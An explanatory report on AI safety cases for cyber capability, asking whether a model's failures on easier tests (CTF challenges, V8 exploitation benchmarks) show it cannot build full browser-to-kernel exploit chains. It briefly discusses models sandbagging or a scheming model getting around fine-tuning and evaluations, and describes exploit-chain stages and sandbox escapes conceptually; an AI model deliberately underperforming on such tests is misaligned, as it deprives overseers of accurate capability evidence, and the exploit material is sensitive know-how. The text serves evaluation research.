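# Inferring that an AI model cannot build full exploit chains from its failures on easier tasks

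## What is a full exploit chain, and which easier tests stand below it?

A full exploit chain is a working attack that combines several software vulnerabilities to get from a web page to control of the operating system. The victim only has to open the page. Spyware vendors build these attacks for their customers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of attacks in 2025, reports that several of the chains discovered that year used three or more vulnerabilities.

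AI developers and outside evaluators want to know whether a model could build such a chain. Having the model try is slow and expensive, and if it succeeds, the tester then has a weapon. So they have often relied on easier tests, arguing that a model that cannot solve hacking puzzles, or cannot exploit one known bug, cannot build a full exploit chain either. This is the rule-out argument. Its strength depends on what a chain contains and how much of that the easier tests leave out.

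A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, and an exploit is the code or data that uses the flaw. One flaw usually gives an attacker only a primitive, which is a limited, repeatable power such as reading part of a program's memory. Software makers also add mitigations, built-in defences that make a flaw harder to exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers chain flaws together because, when all the defences are on, the power to read the kernel's memory is of little use without the power to write to it, and vice versa. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full rights over the machine.

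### From the web page to the kernel

Chrome, a well-documented case, divides its work among separate processes. The browser process has roughly the rights of an ordinary desktop program, while renderers run the code of web pages with restricted rights.

The attack begins in a renderer, where Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, compiles and runs a web page's JavaScript code. If V8 or another part of the renderer contains a suitable flaw, a hostile page can corrupt the process's memory and build up from there to arbitrary code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choice inside the renderer. The attacker then controls the tab and can read or change what the page holds, but Chrome can confine each renderer to one site's data, as Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes. In 2024, V8's developers reported that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023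 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60 per cent of these used a flaw in V8. Two mitigations matter most at this stage. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker does not know where to find them. The V8 heap sandbox confines memory corruption to one region of the renderer's memory.

Code in the renderer can still do little to the rest of the computer, because the renderer runs inside a sandbox. Chromium's design document *Sandbox* assumes that the code inside is malicious. On Windows, the operating system denies the renderer access to almost all files and other resources and prevents it from starting new processes. To do anything more, the renderer must send a request to the browser process, which checks it against a policy. An attacker who escapes the sandbox typically gains the rights of an ordinary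 program started by the user, including access to the user's files. Such escapes are rare enough to be valuable. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes a 2025 escape that worked in 70 to 80 per cent of attempts and still earned the highest reward in Google's programme.

The kernel is the last barrier. An ordinary program must go through the kernel to use files, devices and memory, and the kernel blocks any access the user isn't allowed. An attacker with kernel rights can bypass these checks and read or change almost anything on the machine. The main mitigation is kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR), which hides the locations of the kernel's code and data, as ASLR does for a program's. Carlini and colleagues use KASLR to show why chaining is necessary. An attacker who can write to kernel memory through one flaw doesn't know where to write until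 another flaw reveals the memory layout. Operating systems can also limit which kernel functions unprivileged programs can reach, which leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit.

An exploit chain is full when it gets past every barrier, however many bugs that takes, and one bug can defeat more than one barrier. Chromium warns that a flaw in Windows itself can let code bypass the process sandbox, since there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling the operating system. A single kernel flaw that the renderer can reach may therefore get an attacker past the process sandbox and into the kernel at once. Charrier and colleagues found that all the browser sandbox escapes identified in 2025 went through components of the operating system or the hardware, and none relied on a generic flaw in the browser's own sandbox. In one chain against Android phones, attackers combined a flaw in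 Chrome's renderer with one in a graphics library and one in a graphics driver.

Each exploit in a chain must also work with the privileges gained by the one before it, which may be very limited. For example, Chrome blocks its Windows renderers from calling a large part of the kernel, so a kernel exploit that works from an ordinary user account may be useless from inside a renderer. A chain is also less reliable than its individual exploits. If each of three exploits worked 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work about 42 per cent of the time, and an attacker may get only one attempt.

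The phrase "full chain" sometimes means less than this. TechRadar's *Google will now pay you some serious dough to find security flaws*, from 2023, describes a Google bonus for a "full chain exploit" that ended in an escape from Chrome's sandbox. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M exploits* describes a reward in Google's revised 2026 programme for "full-chain" exploits of Chrome's browser process. An exploit can meet either description without reaching the kernel, so anyone who reads that a model did or did not produce a "full chain" has to check where the chain was supposed to end.

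### Two sandboxes in one browser

Two of Chrome's defences are called sandboxes, and confusing them makes a model look much stronger than it is. The operating system enforces the process sandbox, which surrounds the whole renderer process. The V8 heap sandbox lies inside the renderer and protects one part of that process from another.

V8's developers built the sandbox because they did not expect to eliminate the engine's bugs. Many of these are subtle logic errors in a compiler, which a memory-safe programming language would not prevent. The sandbox lets memory corruption happen but limits where it can spread. The developers reserved a region of memory for the objects that JavaScript code handles, and replaced the raw memory addresses in those objects with positions inside the region or with entries in protected tables outside it. An attacker who corrupts an object can then damage the region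 but needs another vulnerability to reach the rest of the process. V8's current documentation says the sandbox aims to protect "the rest of the process" and does not claim that it protects the rest of the computer.

In the talk *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, Groß (2024), a member of Google's V8 security team, laid out the typical sequence for an attack that enters through V8: a V8 bug, then a bug in the V8 heap sandbox, then a bug in Chrome's process sandbox. The heap sandbox adds a step before the attacker controls the renderer. A model that defeats the heap sandbox and runs its own code controls only the renderer. It must still get past the process sandbox and the kernel, so it has not built a full exploit chain. The same is true of a model that reaches the highest tier of ExploitBench, a set of V8 exploitation tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026)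 likens that tier to taking over an entire tab.

Google's bug rewards give a rough idea of the gap between the easier tests and a full chain. A March 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* listed $20,000 for a controlled write outside the V8 heap sandbox, up to $55,000 for code execution in a renderer, and up to $250,000 for a process-sandbox escape with working code execution. Rewards reflect the harm a bug could do as well as the difficulty of finding it, so the ratios don't measure skill. The conditions also differed, because a testing tool let researchers attacking the heap sandbox read and write inside it without first finding a V8 bug. Google added that it did not yet consider the heap sandbox a full security boundary.

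### Known and unknown bugs

The flaws in a chain may be zero-days or n-days. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. An n-day has already been disclosed or patched, but still endangers machines without the fix. Usage varies a little, and Charrier and colleagues count a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. A full exploit chain can consist entirely of n-days if one machine still has all of them, but an attacker needs zero-days against a fully updated machine.

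N-days are convenient for testing because the tester knows the bug is real and can publish the results with less risk. They also make the task easier, because the patch shows where the bug was and the model may have seen the bug, or even an exploit for it, in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to zero-days, which a model cannot find from memory. Possible help from the patch or training data casts doubt on successes more than on failures. The rule-out argument starts from failures, and a model that fails on an n-day does so despite any such help.

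### What the easier tests leave out

Building a full exploit chain against an updated machine requires finding flaws in large, real programs, turning them into exploits that work while the defences are running, and joining the exploits so that each starts with the access the last one gained. Each of the common tests leaves out some of this work.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges leave out the real software. Their designers plant a flaw in a program, and the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. A "pwn" challenge, which involves exploiting a program's memory errors, often requires a small but complete exploit, from finding the flaw to running code. But the program is usually small, and the player knows that a solution exists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes such benchmarks as relying on synthetic vulnerabilities in relatively small codebases. A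 browser, by contrast, contains millions of lines of code that experts have spent years searching for flaws.

Unlike pwn challenges, crash reproduction tests use real software and don't require an exploit, so neither kind of test is a smaller version of the other. In crash reproduction, the model receives a description of a known bug, often with the program's source code, and has to write an input that triggers the bug. The largest such benchmark that Wang and colleagues list, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks. Success shows that the model can understand a large program well enough to make it run the faulty code. But as Cheng and colleagues note, a proof of concept establishes only that a bug is reachable, not that an attacker could use it to cause harm.

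In one easier test, the model must exploit a supplied bug in real software with mitigations off. In ExploitGym, for example, the model doesn't have to find the bug. It starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and must extend it until it can run code with rights it should not have. With ASLR off, memory addresses are predictable, and with the V8 heap sandbox off, corrupting an object inside the engine can give direct access to the rest of the process's memory.

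The same task with mitigations on comes closest to a link of a real chain. Depending on the target, the mitigations are ASLR, KASLR, the V8 heap sandbox, or stack canaries, which are secret values placed in memory so that a program can detect when an attack has overwritten the data beside them. The tester chooses which defences to include, and they may not be all the defences of a real machine. ExploitGym's browser tasks run V8 in a stand-alone program, with no Chrome process sandbox to escape. Its kernel tasks begin with the model already running code on the target computer, which someone building a full exploit chain would first have to achieve through the browser. Even the hardest of these tests leaves out finding the bug and joining one stage to the next.

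### The position since April 2026

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had written a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and "escaped both renderer and OS sandboxes". In a separate case Anthropic's staff worked with the model to combine a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a step that gained kernel privileges. The resulting web page let an attacker write directly to the kernel of a visitor's machine, so it was a full exploit chain, though built with human help. Both accounts come from the model's developer, which withheld the technical details because the software makers had not yet patched the flaws, so outsiders could not check them at the time. Still, the general weakness of AI systems is no longer a safe basis for ruling out this ability. The rule-out argument now has to be that a particular model, given its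 failures on easier tasks, is not among those that can build a full exploit chain.

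## How does the argument get from failure to inability?

The rule-out argument has three premises:

1. Any model that can build a full exploit chain can also do the easier task.
2. The model failed the test because it cannot do the easier task.
3. The model will still be unable to do the task when people use it outside the test, with whatever tools, instructions and further training they give it.

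The argument has three premises, called here the necessity premise, the test premise and the use premise. Together they imply that the model, as people will use it, cannot build a full exploit chain.

The argument is valid, because if every chain builder can do a task and this model can't, this model isn't a chain builder. But any of its three premises may be false while the other two are true. Suppose a model fails to exploit a known bug in V8. The necessity premise is false if the model could take over the renderer through a flaw outside V8, as two in five Chrome exploits did in the V8 developers' count. The test premise is false if the model would have succeeded with a debugger or ten times the budget. The use premise is false if a customer can later train the model on worked exploits until it succeeds.

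"Cannot" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. A developer defending the necessity premise may imagine a model that can build full chains when given days of computing time and many attempts, but then give the model under test one attempt and an hour. A model that can build chains might fail that test too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes this fault, equivocation, in a checklist of ways that cyber inability arguments go wrong. It also lists circularity, where a test's designers assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability. Testers who expect a model to fail may give it little computing time, and its failure then seems to confirm their assumption.

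Refusal also differs from inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts two examples under one heading: a system "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", and a system that safety training has taught to refuse. The difference matters for the rule-out argument because a model that declines to write an exploit may still know how to write one, and could then do so if someone removed the refusals.

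### Why success on the stages supports less

People also reason in the other direction, from success on the stages to success on the chain, but the necessity premise doesn't support this inference. The premise is that any model able to build a chain can do the easier task, which doesn't limit how many models can do the easier task without being able to build a chain. For example, a model that exploits a V8 bug, escapes a process sandbox and gains kernel rights in three separate tests may still be unable to find such bugs itself or to join the exploits into a chain.

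The argument assumes that a model must be able to do the easier tasks, such as CTF challenges, to build a full exploit chain. To refute this, a critic needs a model that can build a full chain but can't do the CTF challenges. Some common objections instead show that models with high CTF scores still can't attack a real browser. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't refute the assumption. A high score on a test can therefore be weak evidence that a model is dangerous even when a low score is good evidence that it isn't, and the reverse is also possible.

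### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers make the rule-out argument formally in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer carries the burden of proof. The paper adds that system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, arguably already make such arguments implicitly.

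Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be in jail, which corresponds to safeguards around a model. Or he may be an infant who can't yet walk, and then nobody needs a jail. The second reason is an inability argument: the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues give such arguments a standard structure of six claims:

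1. A red team, people who take the attacker's part, has identified strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system cannot do the proxy tasks, even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) on them.
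4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has on these tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the system itself.

The claim that proxy tasks stand in for the strategies is the necessity premise. It covers only the strategies that someone thought of, so the argument also depends on the quality of the red team. The two claims about fine-tuning support the test premise, and the claim about later learning and modification is the use premise.

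Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is hard to show. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once, but can't prove in the same way that the ability is missing. They call fine-tuning on human demonstrations the gold standard for showing inability, but list reasons it might not work. There may be too few examples, or the training may fail for technical reasons. The model may be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations don't contain. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. They also don't expect red teams to find the best scaffolding, the software that links a model to tools and other programs.

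They propose a margin of safety. If a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task, then moderate errors in the test or moderate improvements afterward won't mean that it can do the real one. In their example, testers break a cyberattack down into easier versions, and the margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can manage and the real attack. They rate inability arguments as strong when the margin is large, and give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They rate the arguments as weak in scalability because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Measuring the margin with easier tasks also assumes that tasks get harder for the model in the order people expect, which is an empirical question.

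Buhl and colleagues include the margin in the conditions under which the safety case holds. Their sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding, and for a set amount of additional training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. The finding of inability therefore applies only within the allowance, which is a more modest claim than "this model cannot build a full exploit chain".

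### The cyber template, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Developers are meant to fill in the template, so it reports no results for any real model. The argument starts with the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it down into smaller claims that test results can support.

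The template first divides attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques attackers already use, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a duty to revise the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline. Full exploit chains count as conventional because spyware vendors already build them, so the template relies on testing for them.

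Developers then choose risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues want them to test at least the "easiest" ones, which involve the least sophisticated abilities that could still cause serious harm. They reason that if the model can't help with these, another area of high concern is unlikely. In their example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and a few weeks to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

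Building a full exploit chain is far up the same scale of attacker skill. The template has seven tiers of attacker, and the second highest includes commercial intrusion companies, which have millions of dollars and several months for each operation. Inferring that a model can't do the work at the top because it can't help at the bottom is a rule-out argument based on human skill levels. Goemans and colleagues say only that danger at the top is then "unlikely", and they expect developers to justify their choice of risk models with outside expertise. That caution is sensible because, although an expert who can build a full exploit chain can usually do an apprentice's work, a model need not acquire skills in the order that people do. The template also measures uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's performance. A model could fail to turn an analyst into an apprentice and still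 save an expert weeks on one stage of a chain.

Goemans and colleagues use two sets of CTF challenges as proxy tasks, one on discovering vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. CTF challenges are easy to grade and come at many levels of difficulty. In a discovery task, a model might have to identify the file that contains a flaw and then the faulty code. Goemans and colleagues consider the tasks good enough if staying below the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. Developers have to support this necessity premise with expert judgement or experiments. For a full exploit chain, they would have to explain why CTF challenges indicate what a model can do against a browser.

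In the template, a model can solve some tasks and still fail, because failure means scoring no higher than the apprentice baseline. To set that threshold, evaluators need to know how real non-experts and apprentices perform without AI. Experiments can measure this, although volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals with something to gain. A total score can also hide skills that matter for building a chain, since a model might solve several of the hardest memory-corruption challenges but do badly enough on everything else to fail.

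Developers can then evaluate the model by letting it work alone, letting a person give it hints, or running an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with its help. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests alongside the experiments with people, because a skilled attacker could build an agent (a version of the model that uses tools and acts by itself) that is more capable than the attacker working with a chatbot.

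Finally, developers must show that a low score reflects low ability, which requires elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. When elicitation falls short, it is usually because developers tried less hard than an attacker would, so the standard rises with the attacker's skill and resources. Full exploit chains attract well-funded attackers, so the strictest standard seems appropriate. Under that standard, developers improve the prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning over several rounds, until accidental failures disappear and more work brings little gain. A model may also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this.

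Goemans and colleagues list eight "defeaters", or ways the argument can fail. Two concern novel attacks. Harm may come faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Two others threaten the necessity premise. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the risk models may omit them, and evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to do badly. Two more weaken the test premise. Combined scores may miss part of what a model can do, and a scheming model may get around fine-tuning. The last two affect both the test and use premises. Outsiders may improve a model in ways the evaluators never see, and a state may fine-tune it on a better private collection of vulnerabilities than the evaluators have. Cautious thresholds can make up for some of this, as Goemans and colleagues point out, but they help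 only if the proxy tasks measure the right ability.

### Critiques from 2024 to 2026

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) includes in its list of limitations that models sometimes have abilities researchers do not know about. This objection defeats the rule-out argument if failure on easier tasks is taken as proof of inability, but not if failure is taken only as evidence that the ability is less likely. The weaker version still requires someone to say how much less likely.

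*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends inability arguments to models that manipulate people. It distinguishes direct arguments from indirect ones, which break the harmful act down into the capabilities it requires. Arguing that a model cannot build full exploit chains because it fails easier tasks is indirect in this sense, so it needs an extra inference, from the easier tasks to the full chain, which a direct test of building the chain would avoid.

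The most detailed outside review of an argument of this form concerns a different danger. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The company said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and Gemini had done poorly on proxy tasks for these abilities. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on this safety case and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

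The reviewers challenged DeepMind's necessity premise with two examples of great damage that needed no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's losses fall short of the billion dollars that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a model could carry out a plan without stealth, but they do show that DeepMind assumed the premise more than it demonstrated it.

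The reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that matters, which is that it lacks them in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises similar doubts about an inability argument, including that tools and memory might add abilities the tested model lacked. It says there is a strong case for removing the inability part altogether.

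### The argument in probabilities

Goemans and colleagues concede that their claims are all-or-nothing and suggest attaching probabilities to them. For the rule-out argument, a short calculation shows which doubts matter most. Let C mean that the model, as people will use it, can build a full exploit chain, and F that it fails the test. A model that can build a chain may fail in two ways. With probability v it truly cannot do the easier task, in which case the necessity premise is false for that model. Otherwise it can do the task, and with probability e the test misses the ability. So

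P(F given C) = v + (1 − v)e.

The use premise enters through e, because a test also misses an ability that appears only with better tools or later training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a model which failed can build a chain after all:

P(C given F) = P(C) × P(F given C) ÷ [P(C) × P(F given C) + P(not C) × P(F given not C)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that before the test there is a 20 per cent chance that the model can build a full exploit chain, and that 90 per cent of models that cannot build one fail the test.

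| v: a chain builder cannot do the task | e: the test misses the ability | Chance that a chain builder fails | Chance that a model which failed can build a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.75% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5% | 1.4% |

When both doubts are small, failure cuts the probability that the model can build full chains from 20 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. If the test misses the ability half the time, the probability falls only to about 13 per cent. A badly chosen task weakens the inference as much as a badly run test, because v and e are interchangeable in the formula. If e rises to about 0.9, models that can build chains fail as often as other models, and the result carries no information.

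The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 50 per cent, the same failure leaves a probability of almost 10 per cent that the model can build full chains in the best of the first three cases, and 37 per cent in the other two. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had contributed to a full exploit chain, which makes a low prior for a comparable model harder to defend.

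The formula also gives a probability for the reverse inference, from success to ability. With v and e both at 0.05 and the prior at 20 per cent, a model that passes the easier task has about a 69 per cent chance of being able to build a chain and a 31 per cent chance of being able to do only the easier task.

A high final probability can make a test seem more informative than it was. In the second row of the table, a developer could report 87 per cent confidence that the model cannot build a chain, but the developer was already 80 per cent confident before the test. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend measures of evidence that compare a claim's probability before and after the evidence is considered. They also show how quickly small doubts add up. In a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall,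 assuming the components were independent. By the same arithmetic, the three premises of the rule-out argument would each need about 98.3 per cent.

Nobody has measured v or e for full exploit chains, and safety practitioners often distrust estimates of such quantities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. They estimated the template's defeaters themselves using fifty simulated experts, all copies of the small model GPT-4o-mini. The estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of the eight defeaters and 19 per cent for the other, the scheming model. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can agree and all be wrong. The reviewers of DeepMind's case gave no point estimates, because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

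The formula still helps testers decide what to improve. They can reduce e with more effort, but even in a perfect test, a model that can build full chains would fail with probability v, as the last row of the table shows. Testers can reduce v only by choosing a better task.

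## Which easier tasks must any chain builder be able to do?

Failing an easier task is evidence that a model can't build full exploit chains only if a model that could build them would have succeeded. How safely we can assume this depends on how the task relates to the chain. The task may be the same work with obstacles removed, such as exploiting a V8 bug when the tester supplies the bug and turns off the mitigations. It may be one stage of the chain, such as escaping the process sandbox. Or it may be a different kind of work, as many CTF puzzles are, in which case skill at the task only correlates with the ability to build chains.

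### The same task made easier

If a model can find a bug in V8 and exploit it with every mitigation on, it can almost certainly exploit the same bug when a tester gives it the bug and turns the mitigations off, because it has less to do. Failure on this easier task is therefore strong evidence that a model can't do the full one.

Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that switching off defences such as the V8 heap sandbox changes the capability a test measures. This is a good objection to relying on successes, since a model that exploits V8 without the sandbox may not know how to escape it. The objection is weaker when the model fails, because it failed even without having to escape the sandbox.

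The choice of bug is a bigger problem. Someone building a chain can give up on a bug they can't exploit and look for another, but a test usually assigns the model one bug. The test is then an easier version of exploiting that particular bug, not of finding and exploiting whichever bug in the browser works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bugs in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, since they don't have a working exploit for every task. Two of the models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early after deciding that a bug was unexploitable, and they may sometimes have been right.

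A model's failure to exploit a bug is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability if someone else has exploited that bug under the same conditions. ExploitBench gives models 41 known V8 bugs, with the patches, and leaves the heap sandbox and V8's other defences on. Claude Mythos Preview achieved code execution with 18 of them, so testers can't explain another model's failures on those 18 by saying the task is impossible.

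### Stages and the routes around them

An attacker may be able to avoid a stage altogether, so failure at a stage rules out the chain only if every route needs that stage. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, provide a way to check this. Their subject is AI systems that secretly pursue aims of their own, but they think most tests of dangerous capabilities follow the same four steps:

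1. Evaluators draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows showing how one depends on or influences another. The arrows never lead back in a circle.
2. They write tasks that measure these capabilities.
3. They run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. They combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability.

Balesni and colleagues add that evaluators usually leave the graph unstated. The rule-out argument requires an explicit graph in which each path is a complete way of building a full exploit chain. A capability is then necessary if every path passes through it, and a set of failures rules out the chain if together they block every path. Showing only which capabilities influence others is not enough, because one capability can help with another without being necessary for it.

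Here is a small graph with two routes:

- find flaws → corrupt memory → join the exploits → full exploit chain
- find flaws → misuse design mistakes → join the exploits → full exploit chain

On the memory-corruption route, the attacker gets past the barriers by corrupting the memory of the browser and the operating system. On the other route, the attacker doesn't corrupt memory, but might learn a secret that the browser should have protected or make a request that a privileged program should have refused.

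| What the model cannot do | Memory-corruption route | Design-mistake route | Is the chain ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| Corrupt memory | Blocked | Open | No |
| Misuse design mistakes | Open | Blocked | No |
| Corrupt memory or misuse design mistakes | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| Join the exploits | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |

A model could therefore fail every pwn challenge and every V8 memory-corruption task and still have the design-mistake route open to it.

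Part of that route exists in practice. In a guest post for Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, Röttger (2020) described escaping Chrome's process sandbox by leaking secrets. Chrome's processes use secret values to route messages to one another, and an attacker who learned them could send messages to parts of the system that a renderer shouldn't reach. On Windows, this was enough to read the user's files and run a program outside the sandbox.

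Röttger's attack covers only one stage, though, and all the real-world Chrome exploits in the V8 developers' count began with memory corruption. A model that can exploit design mistakes in a browser can probably corrupt memory too. Failure at memory corruption is therefore substantial evidence, though not proof, that a model can't build full chains. In the notation of the previous section, v is small but not zero. Its exact size is uncertain because the record reflects which routes human attackers found worthwhile, and a model may have different strengths.

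The capabilities a model needs also depend on the target and on whether a person helps. The model doesn't have to find new flaws (zero-days) if the machine lacks recent patches or if a person supplies the flaws. Failure to find zero-days is therefore evidence that a model can't build a full chain alone against an updated machine, but not that it can't build one with help or against an unpatched machine.

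Testers must also decide how broadly to describe a capability. Every full exploit chain has to get past the process sandbox, because by definition it passes every barrier. But testers can only test this with a particular flaw in a particular component, and an attacker can choose a different one. For example, Google Project Zero's *from chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that code in Chrome's renderer could reach directly. With such a flaw, an attacker can skip the separate escape through the browser process, so a model's failure on tests of that escape doesn't rule out its building a full chain.

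The renderer stage has the same problem. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* describes three bugs that together let a malicious website reach the Android kernel. The renderer bug was in WebAudio, the part of Chrome that processes sound, rather than in V8.

An exploit may not require crashing the program first. Lee and Brumley arrange exploitation in five tiers and write that each "strictly enables the next". This is clearly true of the lowest tier, because an input that never reaches the faulty code can't trigger the bug. The next tier requires a crash or a similar visible fault, but Lee and Brumley point out that bugs in V8's compilers rarely cause one. The compiler produces wrong code, and the program may carry on running. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 began with an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal version. With the mitigations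 off, it still achieved code execution.

The graph must also contain every route to a full exploit chain. Balesni and colleagues require it to include all the capabilities that could let a system cause harm, but say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring this. If even one route is missing, testers may wrongly conclude that a model can't build a chain, however many failures they have recorded on the other routes.

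### Routes that the testers did not plan

ExploitGym gives evidence of how often models take a route other than the planned one. Each of its 898 tasks hides a flag that the model can reach only through unauthorised code execution. An attempt counts as a success only if the model reaches the flag by exploiting the supplied bug.

GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 120 through the intended bug and 90 another way. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 157 through the intended bug and 69 another way. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36, most of them (21) without using the intended bug.

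Wang and colleagues saw two patterns in the records of these attempts. Usually the model found a more powerful flaw near the supplied one, such as a less careful input check, and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the supplied bug was unexploitable and looked for an entirely different way in, by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by feeding the program many automatically generated inputs until something broke.

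A test that counts only the intended route records all these attempts as failures. By that count, GPT-5.5 failed 778 tasks, but it still achieved code execution in about one in nine of them. Mythos Preview did so in about one in eleven of its failures. Wang and colleagues have good reason to count this way, because they want to compare models on the same bug and help defenders judge how serious it is. But the rule-out argument concerns whether a model can break into the program at all, so every captured flag should count as a success.

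Some of the unplanned successes may be less impressive than they seem. The programs were old versions with known flaws, some of which the models may have remembered from training, and the mitigations were turned off. The models usually exploited a nearby flaw instead, which probably took much the same skills, so these successes don't show that a model can succeed without being able to exploit memory corruption. Still, failing to exploit one chosen bug is weak evidence about whether a model can exploit a program that contains others.

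The split between planned and unplanned routes also depends on AI judges, which classified each attempt by the bug the model had used. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the experts on all 58. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56, and both of its errors were attempts it labeled as using the intended bug when the model had used another. Only the Claude judge classified Mythos Preview's attempts, so the true number of unplanned routes for that model may be slightly higher than 69.

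### CTF challenges and production targets

CTF challenges vary in how closely they resemble a chain. *From JavaScript to Kernel* (ptr-yudai, 2021) describes "Full Chain", a challenge from Google's 2021 competition that required a browser exploit, a sandbox escape and a step to gain higher privileges, all against a modified version of the latest Chrome. That challenge is an easier version of a full exploit chain, so failing it would be strong evidence that a model cannot build one. Most CTF challenges are much less like a chain, and they differ from production software in size, feedback, time and whether a solution is known to exist.

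In a typical pwn challenge, the solver can read the whole program, but much of the work on a production target is finding out which parts of the code matter. In ExploitBench, for example, the environment for a single V8 bug takes up about 80 gigabytes, including the source code, several builds of the engine and the tools.

A CTF solver knows that a solution exists, so it makes sense to keep trying. On a real target, giving up may be the right decision, so a chain builder needs to judge which bugs deserve more effort. The models that stopped early in ExploitGym might have persisted with a CTF challenge.

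Feedback is clearer in a CTF too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a version of Cybench, a set of CTF challenges from four competitions, that allows up to three answers and checks each against the correct flag. A real target provides no such check. Wang and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at kernel exploitation may crash the system and leave little information about what went wrong.

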